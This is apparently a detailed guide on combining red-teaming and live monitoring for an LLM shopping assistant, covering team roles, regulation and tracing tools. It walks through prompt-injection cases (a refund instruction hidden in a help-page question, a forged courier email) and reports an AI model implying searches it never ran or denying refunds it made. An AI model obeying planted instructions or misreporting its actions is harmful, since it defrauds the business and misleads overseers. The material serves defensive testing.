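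Using the same judge in both layers can easily add to the failures that both miss. For example, a judge might classify "I've arranged that for you" as harmless politeness when the assistant has in fact refunded a stranger's card. The red-team run would then record the attack as unsuccessful, and after release the judge would give a similar live conversation a good score. In the Indian deployment described by *SIM-UT*, the chatbot and the model that evaluated it were both versions of Claude, but physiotherapists had already labelled the correct triage level for each scenario, so the evaluator only had to compare the chatbot's answer with theirs. The shop's code check on refund cards avoids the problem in a similar way.

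If engineers tune the live detector on the red-teaming tool's attack list, it will be best at catching attacks that exploit flaws they have already fixed. A monitor can therefore catch 80% of replayed attacks but only 30% of the attacks that still work. In Liu's detector tests, one product's catch rate fell from 95% on familiar-looking data to 2% on AgentDojo, which suggests that the gap can be even wider.

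Both layers may also rely on the same assumptions about who might attack and how. If the shop's team never considers that customers can edit the text under a help page, it won't test for instructions planted there or log which page the assistant read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) shows a similar pattern in research. It sorts attacks and defences into 28 combinations of system layer and timing. Defences cluster where researchers have studied attacks most, and seven combinations have no defence.

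According to *SAGE* (2026), if some share of failures has a common cause that defeats every layer, adding layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below that share. Suppose five of the shop's 100 flaws involve the forgotten help-page comments, and both layers miss them. Even if testing and monitoring each missed only 1% of the other 95, about five flaws would still escape both. Improving either layer on the attacks it already covers would barely change that total, so it might help more to bring in one person from outside the team who has a different idea of how to cheat the shop.

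Improving a layer can be wasted effort for the same reason. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that cut the rule layer's misses by 20%. But when combined with any three of the judges, the pack caught nothing new, because the judges had already caught every relevant case.

### Would tighter permissions do more?

For refunds to the wrong card, the shop should spend its money on prevention instead of on either kind of detection, because a permission check in the refund service works whether or not anyone foresaw the attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend this kind of control for agents that use tools, including minimal privileges, narrowly defined tools and human approval.

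If half of the shop's 20 surviving flaws can do harm only by sending money to the wrong card, one permission check makes ten of them harmless. That is more than the six that monitoring would catch if it tends to miss the same kinds of flaws as red-teaming.

Permissions, however, cannot stop the assistant from telling a customer that returns are open for 60 days. They also allow a refund to the original card for a kettle that never leaked, because the shop normally grants such requests. Only a pattern across many orders would reveal that fraud. Permission checks can also contain mistakes, so someone has to test them.

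Guardrails are weaker than permissions because most of them have to interpret language. Zhang and colleagues object that guardrails check one input, output or sequence of actions at a time and cannot detect a failure that develops across the whole workflow. This is a fair criticism of a filter on incoming messages, but it applies less to a hard limit on refunds. The shop should therefore set permissions first, then use testing and monitoring to find the harm that permitted actions can still do.

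### When testing never stops

Many teams now run red-team attacks every night and on every change, sometimes against the live service. They also build tests from live traffic. The distinction between testing before release and monitoring after it may therefore seem out of date.

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then looked for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those categories, the replays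 predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%.

Replaying conversations could also have revealed a new failure before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI learned of this only after release, but a later check showed that an automated audit of the replayed conversations would have found it.

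The replays greatly underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The main cause appears to have been a mismatch between the test and live environments. Rare failures are also hard to find with replays. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

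Continuous testing makes timing less important, but testing and monitoring still provide different information. A test can show that an attack would work, but only live records can show whether anyone has used it, how often and against which customers. Replays also depend on monitoring to collect the conversations first.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

A monitor's alert about a fraudulent refund is useless if nobody reads it. In Yang's data, one judge flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review instead of blocking them. If every flag counts as a catch, the judge missed 1.4% of the actions and was the most accurate of the four. If nobody reviews the flags, it missed 9.8%, an ordinary rate among the four.

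The same correction applies to the shop if its staff act in time on only half of the alerts. A monitor that detects 70% of the surviving flaws then stops only 35% of them, and 13 of the original 100 flaws remain harmful instead of six. If the monitor tends to miss the same flaws as red-teaming, 17 remain, compared with 20 without monitoring. The team should therefore account for how often staff act in time when it estimates how much monitoring helps.

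Responding to incidents may also take longer than for ordinary software. Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units of time to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for other services. (Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit.) People reported many of these incidents, and their reports often went to the wrong team first.

Unread alerts still have some value as records. After a customer complains, stored traces can show when the fraud began and which other orders it affected. That helps the shop repair the damage, although stopping the fraud would help much more.

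### Has anyone measured the second layer?

No published study appears to compare the same LLM application under testing alone, monitoring alone and both together. Such a study would show how many harmful failures the second layer prevents, and at what cost. More broadly, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that real-world evidence is stronger for some technical safeguards than for others.

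In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe the nearest commercial example, a customer-support agent at the Brazilian bank Nubank. They tested 29 configurations of the agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, using invented results in place of output from the bank's real systems. They then ran the chosen model in a live A/B test. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction.

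This is good evidence that simulation can find a version worth testing on real customers. It does not show what either layer added to security, because the study measured service quality and included no versions that had skipped the simulations for comparison.

The shop could make its own rough measurement. It could ask someone who has seen neither the attack list nor the detector's rules to find new ways of cheating the test copy. The team would keep the successful attacks that its pre-release tests miss, then check how many of them the live monitor flags. If the monitor flagged 15 out of 50, its catch rate on missed attacks would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a 30% catch rate from a 70% one.

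## Who does which part of the work

Acting on a test result or an alert usually takes staff from several departments. Security staff attack the application and investigate abuse. AI engineers write the prompts, choose the model, build the tools and maintain the offline tests. Platform operations staff run the servers, the release process and the monitoring platform. Product managers decide what the application is for and which mistakes customers will tolerate, and compliance staff work out what the law and the company's contracts require. In a small company, one engineer may do the first three jobs.

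These groups need each other's knowledge. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, describes a test of a car maker's Japanese chatbot. When the testers asked in English about the legal blood alcohol limit, the chatbot answered with the laws of English-speaking countries. A security tester who didn't know Japanese driving law could easily have marked that answer as correct. At the shop, a tester may need to ask the product manager whether a £38 refund without a return is fraud or good service.

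### One finding, from discovery to closure

Suppose a security tester at the shop uses the test copy to post a question under a help page, with a refund instruction hidden in the question. The tester then logs in as an invented customer who has just bought a £600 laptop, and asks the assistant something that brings up the page. In six of 20 attempts, the assistant refunds the £600 and the customer keeps the laptop. No permission check stops the refund, because the money goes to the original card within 14 days of delivery.

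| Stage | Who does the work | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the finding | A second tester repeats the attack | Security lead |
| Rate its severity | Security and fraud staff estimate the possible loss | Security lead, using a written scale |
| Limit the damage | Platform operations staff remove customers' questions from the live search | Engineer on call |
| Look for past abuse | Operations staff search stored traces, and fraud staff check the accounts | Compliance staff, on whether the shop must report anything |
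| Fix the cause | AI engineers and payments engineers | Product manager, on any new refund rule |
| Retest | The tester who found the flaw | Security lead |
| Release the fix | Platform operations staff | Product manager, once the security lead accepts the retest |
| Watch for its return | AI engineers keep a regression test, and a fraud analyst reads the alerts | Security lead, who closes the finding |

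The first disagreement is often about severity. OWASP suggests four levels, from low to critical, and reserves "critical" for immediate safety or security risks. The security lead should rate this flaw critical because anyone can post a question and each success costs the shop up to £600. An AI engineer might rate it medium because the attack fails 14 times out of 20, but an attacker can try again, and at that rate ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. The product manager can appeal to the head of risk, but the rating should stand in the meantime so that a long argument doesn't delay the fix.

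The engineer on call needs authority to act before anyone has settled that argument. Removing customers' questions from the search makes the assistant slightly less helpful. Switching off refunds would be safer, but at a million requests a day it would send about 50,000 refund requests to human staff. The shop should agree in advance who can order each step, including overnight.

The AI engineers should do only part of the repair, even though the model produced the refund request. They can permanently keep customers' questions out of the prompt, but an attacker may find another way to plant the same instruction. The payments engineers can change the refund service so that any refund above £100 waits until the warehouse receives the goods. The product manager should choose the £100 limit, since it will also delay honest customers' refunds.

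OWASP's sequence of activities follows the fix with a retest and another report. Under it, risk management staff, rather than the testers, decide what to do about each risk. If the retest still produces an occasional refund, the head of risk at the shop should either block the release or accept the remaining risk in writing.

The security lead should close the finding only after the fix is live, the regression test runs on each change, and someone has triggered the new alert on purpose to check that it reaches the fraud analyst. If that analyst changes jobs, the alert needs a new owner.

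### What organisations report doing

Human checking was the most common way to evaluate deployed agents in a 2025 study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues. *Measuring Agents in Production* draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, collected between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use. Among the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation, 74% reported that subject experts, operators or users checked the agent's output, compared with 52% for LLM judges and 42% for fixed rules. Because so few people answered, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

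Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review its work. The judge sent responses with low confidence scores to experts, and the team checked a random sample of the others.

The interviewees put quality ahead of security, which they handled mainly through restrictions such as giving an agent read-only access. This is fairly sensible for an internal tool, and 52% of the surveyed agents mainly served employees. But 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data, which a read-only agent can still leak. The approach suits the shop's assistant even less, because the assistant serves the public and can spend money.

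Pan and colleagues recruited people through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and their own professional networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews are more useful for explaining why teams work as they do.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has a much larger sample, with 1,340 responses from a public survey in late 2025. LangChain sells monitoring and evaluation software, so respondents are probably more likely than average to use such software. In the table, observability means any form of recording what an agent does, and detailed tracing means a team can inspect individual steps and tool calls.

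| Practice | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | Not reported |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

If 94% of respondents with live agents record what the agents do and 22.8% evaluate nothing, at least 17% must keep records without scoring them. Those teams can investigate a customer's complaint, but they would probably not notice a gradual fall in quality. In LangChain's earlier survey, *State of AI Agents*, 39.8% mentioned offline evaluation and 32.5% mentioned online evaluation. Both practices seem to be growing, although the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

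About 63% of respondents to LangChain's later survey worked in technology, and 49% worked in companies with fewer than 100 people, which may not have a separate security team. Among respondents in organisations with at least 2,000 employees, security was the second most common obstacle to putting agents into production after quality, cited by 24.9%.

Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), another vendor's survey of engineering leaders, found that teams mostly do evaluation in-house. LangChain's survey and the main results of Pan and colleagues give no figure for red teaming, so the surveys don't show how many teams combine red teaming with monitoring, or how many have an outsider test their work.

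### What official guidance assigns

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *AI Red Teaming Guide*, a community summary, places assigning roles under Govern, recording what a system is for and whom it affects under Map, red teaming under Measure, and live monitoring and incident response under Manage. The functions don't correspond to departments, so each company has to decide who is responsible for each one. The shop could make the head of risk responsible for Govern, the product manager for Map, the security lead for Measure and the head of platform operations for Manage.

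NIST's more recent work on monitoring suggests that many organisations haven't settled this question. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants asked who should monitor AI systems and who should repair the damage after an incident. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with blind spots and overconfidence. These remarks come from the organisers' notes and don't measure how common the problem is, but the participants included model developers, companies that deploy AI and staff from US federal agencies.

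OWASP is more specific about the testing itself. Its guide divides the work into four phases, which the shop could assign as follows:

- **Model:** AI engineers test a new model's resistance to attack before adopting it.
- **Implementation:** Security staff and AI engineers try to get past the guardrails and plant text in the help pages.
- **System:** Security and platform operations staff test the surrounding software, such as the refund service.
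- **Runtime:** Product and fraud staff examine how customers and employees could misuse the assistant, or trust it too much.

OWASP also recommends a chart showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed during an incident. It suggests that clear procedures for escalating critical problems to senior management may be the most important test of a mature red team. OWASP warns that AI red teaming has limited value in an organisation that doesn't already have sound practices for writing secure software.

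In 2026 OWASP released a longer manual with eight phases, from planning to repair. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it, explains that the last phase turns every confirmed exploit into a regression test and a detection rule for the monitoring team. The manual was still open for public comment in July, so details may change.

The EU AI Act is binding law. A company's duties under it depend on the system's risk category and the company's place in the supply chain, according to Agent Liability EU, a legal information site. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with several exceptions. The dates below are from a summary by the law firm Cooley.

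| Who has the duty | Main duties for testing and monitoring | Starting date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
| Maker of one of the largest such models | Also test it against attacks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Company launching a chatbot | Make sure users know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
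| Provider of a stand-alone high-risk system | Test it before release, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of high-risk AI built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It also needs a plan to collect and analyse information about the system's performance throughout its life. A company that only uses someone else's high-risk system has narrower duties, which include monitoring the system and telling the provider about risks. The amendment gives small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, more flexibility in how they monitor their systems after release.

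The shop rents its model, so the duties in the first two rows fall on the model's maker. The Act's high-risk uses include decisions about employment, education, credit and insurance, but not answering questions about kettles or issuing refunds. The shop's main duty under the Act is therefore to make clear that customers are talking to AI. If the shop later let the assistant decide which customers could buy on credit, the shop would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. For now, its best reasons to test refunds are the money it could lose and its liability for what the assistant tells customers.

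### Three ways to organise the testers

A central security team can test every application in the company. Its members may recognise a flaw they have seen in another application, and their manager isn't responsible for meeting any product's launch date. The main problem is capacity. Suppose the company has 12 product teams that each release a change every week, and a manual test takes two days. Three central testers together have 15 working days a week, enough to test seven of the 12 releases. The other five teams must wait or release without a manual test.

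Testers inside a product team can attack a change on the day an engineer writes it. They also know the product's rules, such as when a refund doesn't need a return. But they report to the manager whose launch they might delay, and they may know little about software that other teams own. A tester in the assistant's team might find the laptop flaw and suggest a better prompt, without realising that the refund service could hold the payment.

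An outside assessor doesn't share the company's habits and can bring skills the company lacks. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page lists a guide to choosing one. But a NIST workshop participant complained that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events". If the model's provider replaces the model a month after the assessment, the report covers a version of the application that is no longer in use.

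OWASP's guide describes five unnamed but influential AI organisations that mix these arrangements. One has an AI red team that works alongside its ordinary security team. Another brings in outside contributors with expertise ranging from natural sciences to ethics and also automates some of its attacks. A company with three testers will have to be more selective than these well-funded organisations.

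The testers' training also affects what they look for. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed about red-teaming datasets, 20 treated red teaming as a search through possible prompts. They cared about how widely they had searched and how often attacks succeeded. The other two, who had backgrounds in language processing, treated it as detecting unsuitable content and measured results against labelled examples. A fraud investigator would probably start by checking whether any money had moved. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for teams that combine several kinds of expertise and examine the whole system as well as the model.

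The shop would do best to divide the work by how often it recurs. Testers in the product team can run automated attacks after every change. The central team can write the severity scale and save its 15 days a week for changes that give an application new powers. An outside assessor is worth hiring before a major change of that kind, such as letting the assistant issue refunds above £100 without waiting for a return. Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming* advises development and security teams to decide together when and how often to test.

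### Should builders test their own work?

The people who built an application know where to attack it. The shop's AI engineers know that the search includes customers' questions, while an outsider who sees only the chat window may never think to plant a malicious question. OWASP therefore suggests giving testers some inside knowledge when an application connects deeply to a company's other systems. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. One team's failure is limited evidence, but it suggests that an independent tester with poor access may offer little more than reassurance.

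However, builders have reasons to approve their own work. A serious finding delays their launch and may embarrass the colleague who wrote the code. Participants in NIST's workshops described pressure to "move fast and break things", even where mistakes have grave consequences. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

Independent testers have incentives too. A central security team takes the blame for a theft but not for sales lost to a delayed launch, so it may be too strict. An outside firm may be lenient because it wants its client to hire it again. It may also fill its report with trivial findings to justify its fee.

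NIST's framework offers a reasonable compromise by recommending regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. The EU AI Act relies more heavily on the system's provider. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, it lets the provider carry out its own conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A provider can also decide that its system qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk category. The European Commission proposed removing the duty to register exempted systems in a public database, but according to Cooley, the EU's legislators kept it, so outsiders will be able to see which providers have used the exemption.

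The shop can ask its AI engineers to help plan the attacks, where their knowledge of the system is most useful. Their incentives do the most harm when they judge the results, so the shop can have someone outside their team grade the results and rate the severity. It should also set the conditions for release before anyone sees the results, because a team that has just missed a threshold will easily find reasons to lower it.

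To check whether its product team is too lenient, the shop could have the team and a central tester each rate the severity of the next 20 findings without seeing the other's ratings. Suppose the product team gives the lower rating 14 times, the higher rating twice and the same rating four times. If neither side tended to rate lower, a split that uneven would occur less than one time in 200. The split wouldn't show which side was right, because the central tester might be exaggerating. To find out, the shop would need to compare both sets of ratings with the damage similar flaws had actually caused.

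## Passing traces and findings between the tools

Suppose the shop's testers use Promptfoo and its fraud analyst uses Langfuse. After an attack, Promptfoo has the message and the assistant's reply, while Langfuse has the record of what the assistant did in between. The testers need that record to know whether the attack moved any money. The analyst needs the testers' findings to know what to watch for, and the testers need the incidents the analyst finds to try the same tricks on the next version.

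### One attack in two tools

Promptfoo and Langfuse can match their records if both use the same identifier for the same request. Promptfoo's *Tracing* describes how this works, and at the shop it would go as follows:

1. Promptfoo sends an attack to the test copy of the assistant. The web request includes a header, a line of extra information, called traceparent.
2. The assistant handles the message as usual. It puts the trace identifier from the header on each span and sends the spans to Langfuse.
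3. Promptfoo receives the reply, waits a few seconds and asks Langfuse for the spans with that identifier.
4. Promptfoo uses those spans to grade the attack and displays them beside the result.

The traceparent header, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, has four parts: a version number, a 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character identifier for the span that sent the request, and two characters of flags. The trace identifier is in practice a random 128-bit number, so separate tools can generate their own with almost no chance of duplicates. In the trace, the span identifier places the assistant's steps under the attack that caused them.

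Promptfoo starts a new trace each time it runs a test case. If it sends the same attack five times, the tester gets five traces and can see which ones led to a refund. A multi-turn conversation stays in one trace.

### Fetching and forwarding

In the steps above, Promptfoo fetches the trace from the platform that stores it. It can do this with Langfuse, Braintrust and Grafana Tempo, an open-source store for traces. Alternatively, the assistant can send its spans directly to a receiver built into Promptfoo, which can forward them to another platform.

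| | Fetching | Receiving and forwarding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the assistant sends its spans | Its usual platform | Promptfoo |
| Changes to the test copy | It must use the identifier in the header | The same, plus a new address for its spans |
| Access that Promptfoo needs | A key that can read the platform's traces | A key that can write to the platform, if it forwards |
| Main cause of delay | The platform may take time to make spans searchable | The assistant may hold spans back to send in batches |

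By default, the receiver accepts spans only from the same machine, so forwarding suits an engineer who runs both programs on one laptop. Promptfoo advises anyone who opens the receiver to other machines to restrict access to trusted networks.

Fetching is usually the better choice for a shared test copy. It also checks the shop's own tracing, since a span that goes missing during a test would probably be lost in a real incident too. The main risk is that a key on a tester's laptop may open customers' conversations as well as test traces if Langfuse keeps both in the same project, so the shop should give the test copy its own project.

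### Why a trace may not arrive

If the assistant ignores the header, it starts a trace under a new identifier and Promptfoo finds nothing. A partial failure is harder to notice. For example, if the refund service runs on another server and the assistant calls it without passing the header on, the trace will show that the assistant asked for a refund but not what the refund service did.

Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* describes the same break in applications that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. The application and the tool server produced separate traces, with nothing to link them. OpenTelemetry now has conventions for passing the trace identifier between the two, but both sides have to follow them. Braintrust's trace identifiers may differ from OpenTelemetry's, so the application also has to copy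 the OpenTelemetry identifier from the header into the span's metadata.

The spans also have to arrive before Promptfoo looks for them. Promptfoo's example for Tempo waits three seconds, so it would often look too early if the assistant sent its spans in batches every five seconds. Promptfoo's documentation recommends sending each span immediately during tests and batching them only in production. For short-lived programs such as serverless functions, Langfuse advises developers to send any waiting data before the program exits, because otherwise it may arrive late or never.

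Older ways of sending data to Langfuse can delay it by up to ten minutes, which makes fetching it impractical. For 300 single-message attacks sent one at a time, a three-second wait after each adds 15 minutes, while a ten-minute wait would add 50 hours. Data appears in real time if the application uses version 4.7.0 or later of Langfuse's Python library, or 5.4.0 or later of its JavaScript library. An application that sends OpenTelemetry data directly must add a header that selects version 4 of Langfuse's ingestion. Langfuse warns that the header alone does not fix spans in an old or incomplete format.

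Langfuse set 16 November 2026 as the date for removing the deprecated parts of its cloud service. Even after that, OpenTelemetry data sent directly without the header can be late. One Langfuse page gives the maximum delay as ten minutes and another gives 15, but during one incident reported on its status page, data from older libraries was more than an hour behind.

If the test copy keeps only a random 10% sample of its traces, about 270 of 300 attacks will have no trace. The shop should keep every trace from its test copy. It should also record the content of tool calls there, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. The test copy's customers are invented, so privacy is no obstacle.

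### Grading what the assistant did

The laptop attack shows how a reply can mislead a grader. Suppose the shop's code has already paid the £600, but in the last call the model follows the returns policy and explains that the customer must send the laptop back first. A grader that reads only the reply would record a good refusal.

| Reply | Refund tool | Verdict from the reply alone | What happened |
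| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses the refund | Did not run | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| Refuses the refund | Paid £600 | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
| Promises a refund | Did not run | Attack succeeded | False promise, but no theft |
| Promises a refund | Paid £600 | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |

The errors in the middle rows can partly cancel out, which makes them harder to spot. Suppose 12 of 300 attacks obtain a refund, but the assistant denies issuing it in five of those cases. In nine other cases, it promises a refund that it never makes. A grader that sees only the replies will count 7 + 9 = 16 successes, a rate of 5.3% instead of the true 4%. The total looks plausible even though the grader has missed five successful attacks.

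With the trace, ordinary code can do much of the grading. Promptfoo can check whether a tool ran, what inputs it received and in what order several tools ran. Another check uses a model to judge whether the agent achieved a stated goal. For the laptop attack, the shop could require that the trace contain no refund spans.

That check would also pass if the trace never arrived, because a missing trace contains zero refund spans. The shop should pair it with a check for a span that must exist, ideally the one for the whole request. That span ends last, so its arrival suggests that the earlier spans have arrived too. If it is missing, the shop should record an error instead of a pass.

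A refund span shows that the assistant requested a refund, but the refund service may have rejected the request. The result stored in the span usually shows whether money moved. The test copy's payment records show this for certain, so the shop could check refunds without the trace. Traces are more valuable for actions that change no records. If an attacker gets the assistant to look up a stranger's order, and the assistant leaves the order out of its reply, the lookup may appear only in the trace.

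### Attacks guided by traces

Promptfoo can also give the model that writes the attacks a summary of the trace after each attempt. The summary lists which tools ran, whether a guardrail blocked anything, what errors occurred and how long the steps took, and the model uses it to decide what to try next. At the shop, the summary might show that a message got past the guardrail and failed only at the refund service, so further rewording to fool the guardrail would not help.

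A fraudster on the shop's website can't see the traces. The reply "Sorry, I can't help with that" looks the same whether a guardrail, the model or the refund service stopped the request. A test guided by traces therefore assumes an attacker with inside information, such as an employee or someone who has obtained the logs. Its success rate tends to overstate what an outsider could achieve in the same number of attempts.

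There is still a good case for giving the attacker this help. A real fraudster may spend weeks on a scheme and share results with others, while an automated test stops after a few attempts, so the extra information partly makes up for the lack of time. Outsiders can also infer some of this information from response times and error messages. The purpose of the test is to find flaws, and the trace can help find them faster.

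However, teams should report attack success rates separately for runs with and without traces in the attacks. Once a team enables tracing for red teaming, Promptfoo by default uses traces for both grading and attacks. A team that wanted only better grading could see its attack success rate rise and conclude that the new version of its assistant is weaker. The shop could turn off traces in attacks for its weekly comparison and leave them on when testers are looking for new flaws.

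### Shared names for the steps

A tool that reads another tool's traces has to identify which span records the refund. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions address this with agreed names for common operations and their details. Greptime describes the conventions for generative AI, which the shop's traces would use roughly as follows.

| Step | Agreed name | Some of its fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
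| Whole agent run | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | `gen_ai.agent.name` |
| Model call | `chat` and the model's name | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Refund | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name`, and optionally `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| Judge's verdict | `gen_ai.evaluation.result` | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` |

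The last row is an event attached to the telemetry, not a span. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) stresses that OpenTelemetry only carries such a verdict, and another program has to produce it. Promptfoo uses the same evaluation fields for its own grades. When it fetches a trace from Langfuse, it translates the records into the agreed names, so one check for a refund can work wherever the trace came from.

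The names are still changing. According to Greptime, an OpenTelemetry working group began work on them in April 2024, and as of May 2026 each of the last five main releases had changed them. The project created a separate repository for the generative AI conventions on 5 May 2026 (OpenTelemetry, 2026) and moved the definitions there in June with release 1.42.0 of the main conventions. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only redirects readers.

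Wang found no official release from the new repository as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the repository was still marked "Development". Moving the generative AI names there lets them develop on their own schedule, but it has not made them stable.

An alert can miss events when a tracing library uses an old attribute name. For example, OpenTelemetry replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37. It tells the makers of existing tracing libraries not to switch to newer names by default, so two parts of one application may use different versions for a long time. If the shop's alert filters on the new name and the refund service's library still uses the old one, the alert will count zero refunds, and the failure will look like a day without fraud.

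Holloran advises pinning the versions of the tracing libraries. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) uses a collector to rename fields from other schemes before any platform receives them. A team can also test for the problem by using a program called Weaver to compare the telemetry that an application emits with the GenAI semantic conventions, as described in OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026).

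A trace can use the correct field name and still record the wrong token count, because providers count input tokens differently. As Holloran explains, OpenAI's input count includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's leaves them out. If 9,000 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt came from a cache, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic would report 1,000. OpenTelemetry's field should contain the full 10,000, so the tracing code has to add the cached tokens to Anthropic's count.

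### No agreed format for security findings

The conventions specify where to record a judge's score, but Wang's list of what they covered in August includes no place for a guardrail's decision or a detected attack. In May 2026, *OTEP*, by the GitHub user eeee2345, proposed adding five fields for threats detected while an agent runs: the rule that matched, the rule set it came from, the severity, the action taken (allow, block, warn or ask a person) and an identifier for linking related records.

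One reviewer objected that the proposal named particular rule sets, which could make them look privileged. A project member then explained that OpenTelemetry doesn't generally use this type of proposal for naming conventions, and suggested continuing in the new repository. The contributor promised to take the substance there and closed the proposal on 16 May, less than a day after opening it. OpenTelemetry made no decision on the idea itself.

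A separate draft for guardrail checks also remains unmerged, but Microsoft already ships something similar. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires a risk category and a severity, with optional fields for a score between 0 and 1 and the policy that triggered the finding. It forbids personal data in the notes about a risk. In Microsoft's Python library, a guardrail's span should be nested under the operation it protects, so a blocked refund would appear directly below the refund call.

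Both formats describe a detector's verdict on one live event, but a confirmed finding passed from the shop's testers to its engineers also needs the input, the expected behaviour and the version tested. For now the shop will have to choose its own field names for these. It should use them alongside the agreed names so that other tools can still read the rest of the span.

### From a red-team result to a test and an alert

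A red-team report goes out of date as soon as someone changes the assistant, so each confirmed finding needs a record that outlasts the report. Braintrust (2026) recommends storing the attack or the full conversation, the expected safe behaviour, the source, the severity, the affected feature, the model, an owner and the condition for a rerun. Braintrust sells a product that stores such records, but the same fields would work equally well in Langfuse or in a file beside the code. The shop's record for the laptop flaw adds a few fields that a later tester would need.

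| Field | Entry for the laptop flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Source | Manual test, with the trace identifiers of all 20 attempts |
| Severity, feature and owner | Critical; refunds; security lead |
| Input | The planted question and the customer's message |
| Starting state | An invented customer whose £600 laptop arrived two days before the test |
| Result | A refund without a return in six of 20 attempts |
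| Expected behaviour | No payment until the warehouse has the laptop, and a useful answer to the customer's question |
| Versions | Model, prompt, application code and search index |
| How to grade it | Code that reads the test copy's payment records |
| When to rerun it | After any change to the model, prompt, search or refund service |
| Links | The fix, the regression test and the alert |

The expected behaviour includes a useful answer because an assistant that refused to discuss laptops at all would otherwise pass. The record should also contain the evidence itself, since a trace identifier is useless once the platform deletes the trace. When a team configures trace storage in Promptfoo, it deletes traces after 30 days by default.

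It is easy to get the version wrong when two tools share a prompt. Promptfoo's *Langfuse integration* lets a test load its prompt from Langfuse by version number or by a label such as "production". The label suits a release gate, which should test the prompt that customers will get. But the label moves whenever someone promotes a new version of the prompt, so the record of each finding should include the version number.

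The regression test repeats the input. Ten clean runs in a row would almost rule out the attack's original 30% success rate, but they would still happen 74% of the time if the fix had only cut the rate to 3%. The engineers might also have blocked only the exact wording of the planted line. The shop should therefore add variants with different wording, products and places to hide the instruction. It should withhold some of them from the engineers so that they can't tailor the fix to the tests.

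Braintrust suggests running the most severe cases on each relevant change and the full set before a release. For a prompt-injection case, it advises checking whether the model refused and whether the application withheld sensitive information and avoided the harmful tool call. In the shop's release gate, the laptop attack would be one of the severe tests that must never fail.

The alert should trigger on the outcome, because the next fraudster will probably use different words. After the fix, the shop can set an alert for any refund above £100 that goes out before the warehouse receives the goods. This would also catch a bug in the refund service unrelated to prompt injection.

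### From a live incident to a test case

Findings also pass from monitoring back to red-teaming when something goes wrong in production. Suppose a customer pastes a forged email into the chat, in which the courier apologises for losing a parcel. The assistant treats the email as genuine and refunds £80 to the original card, although the order record shows that the parcel arrived nine days ago. The fraud analyst notices the fraud when the same email turns up in a second conversation.

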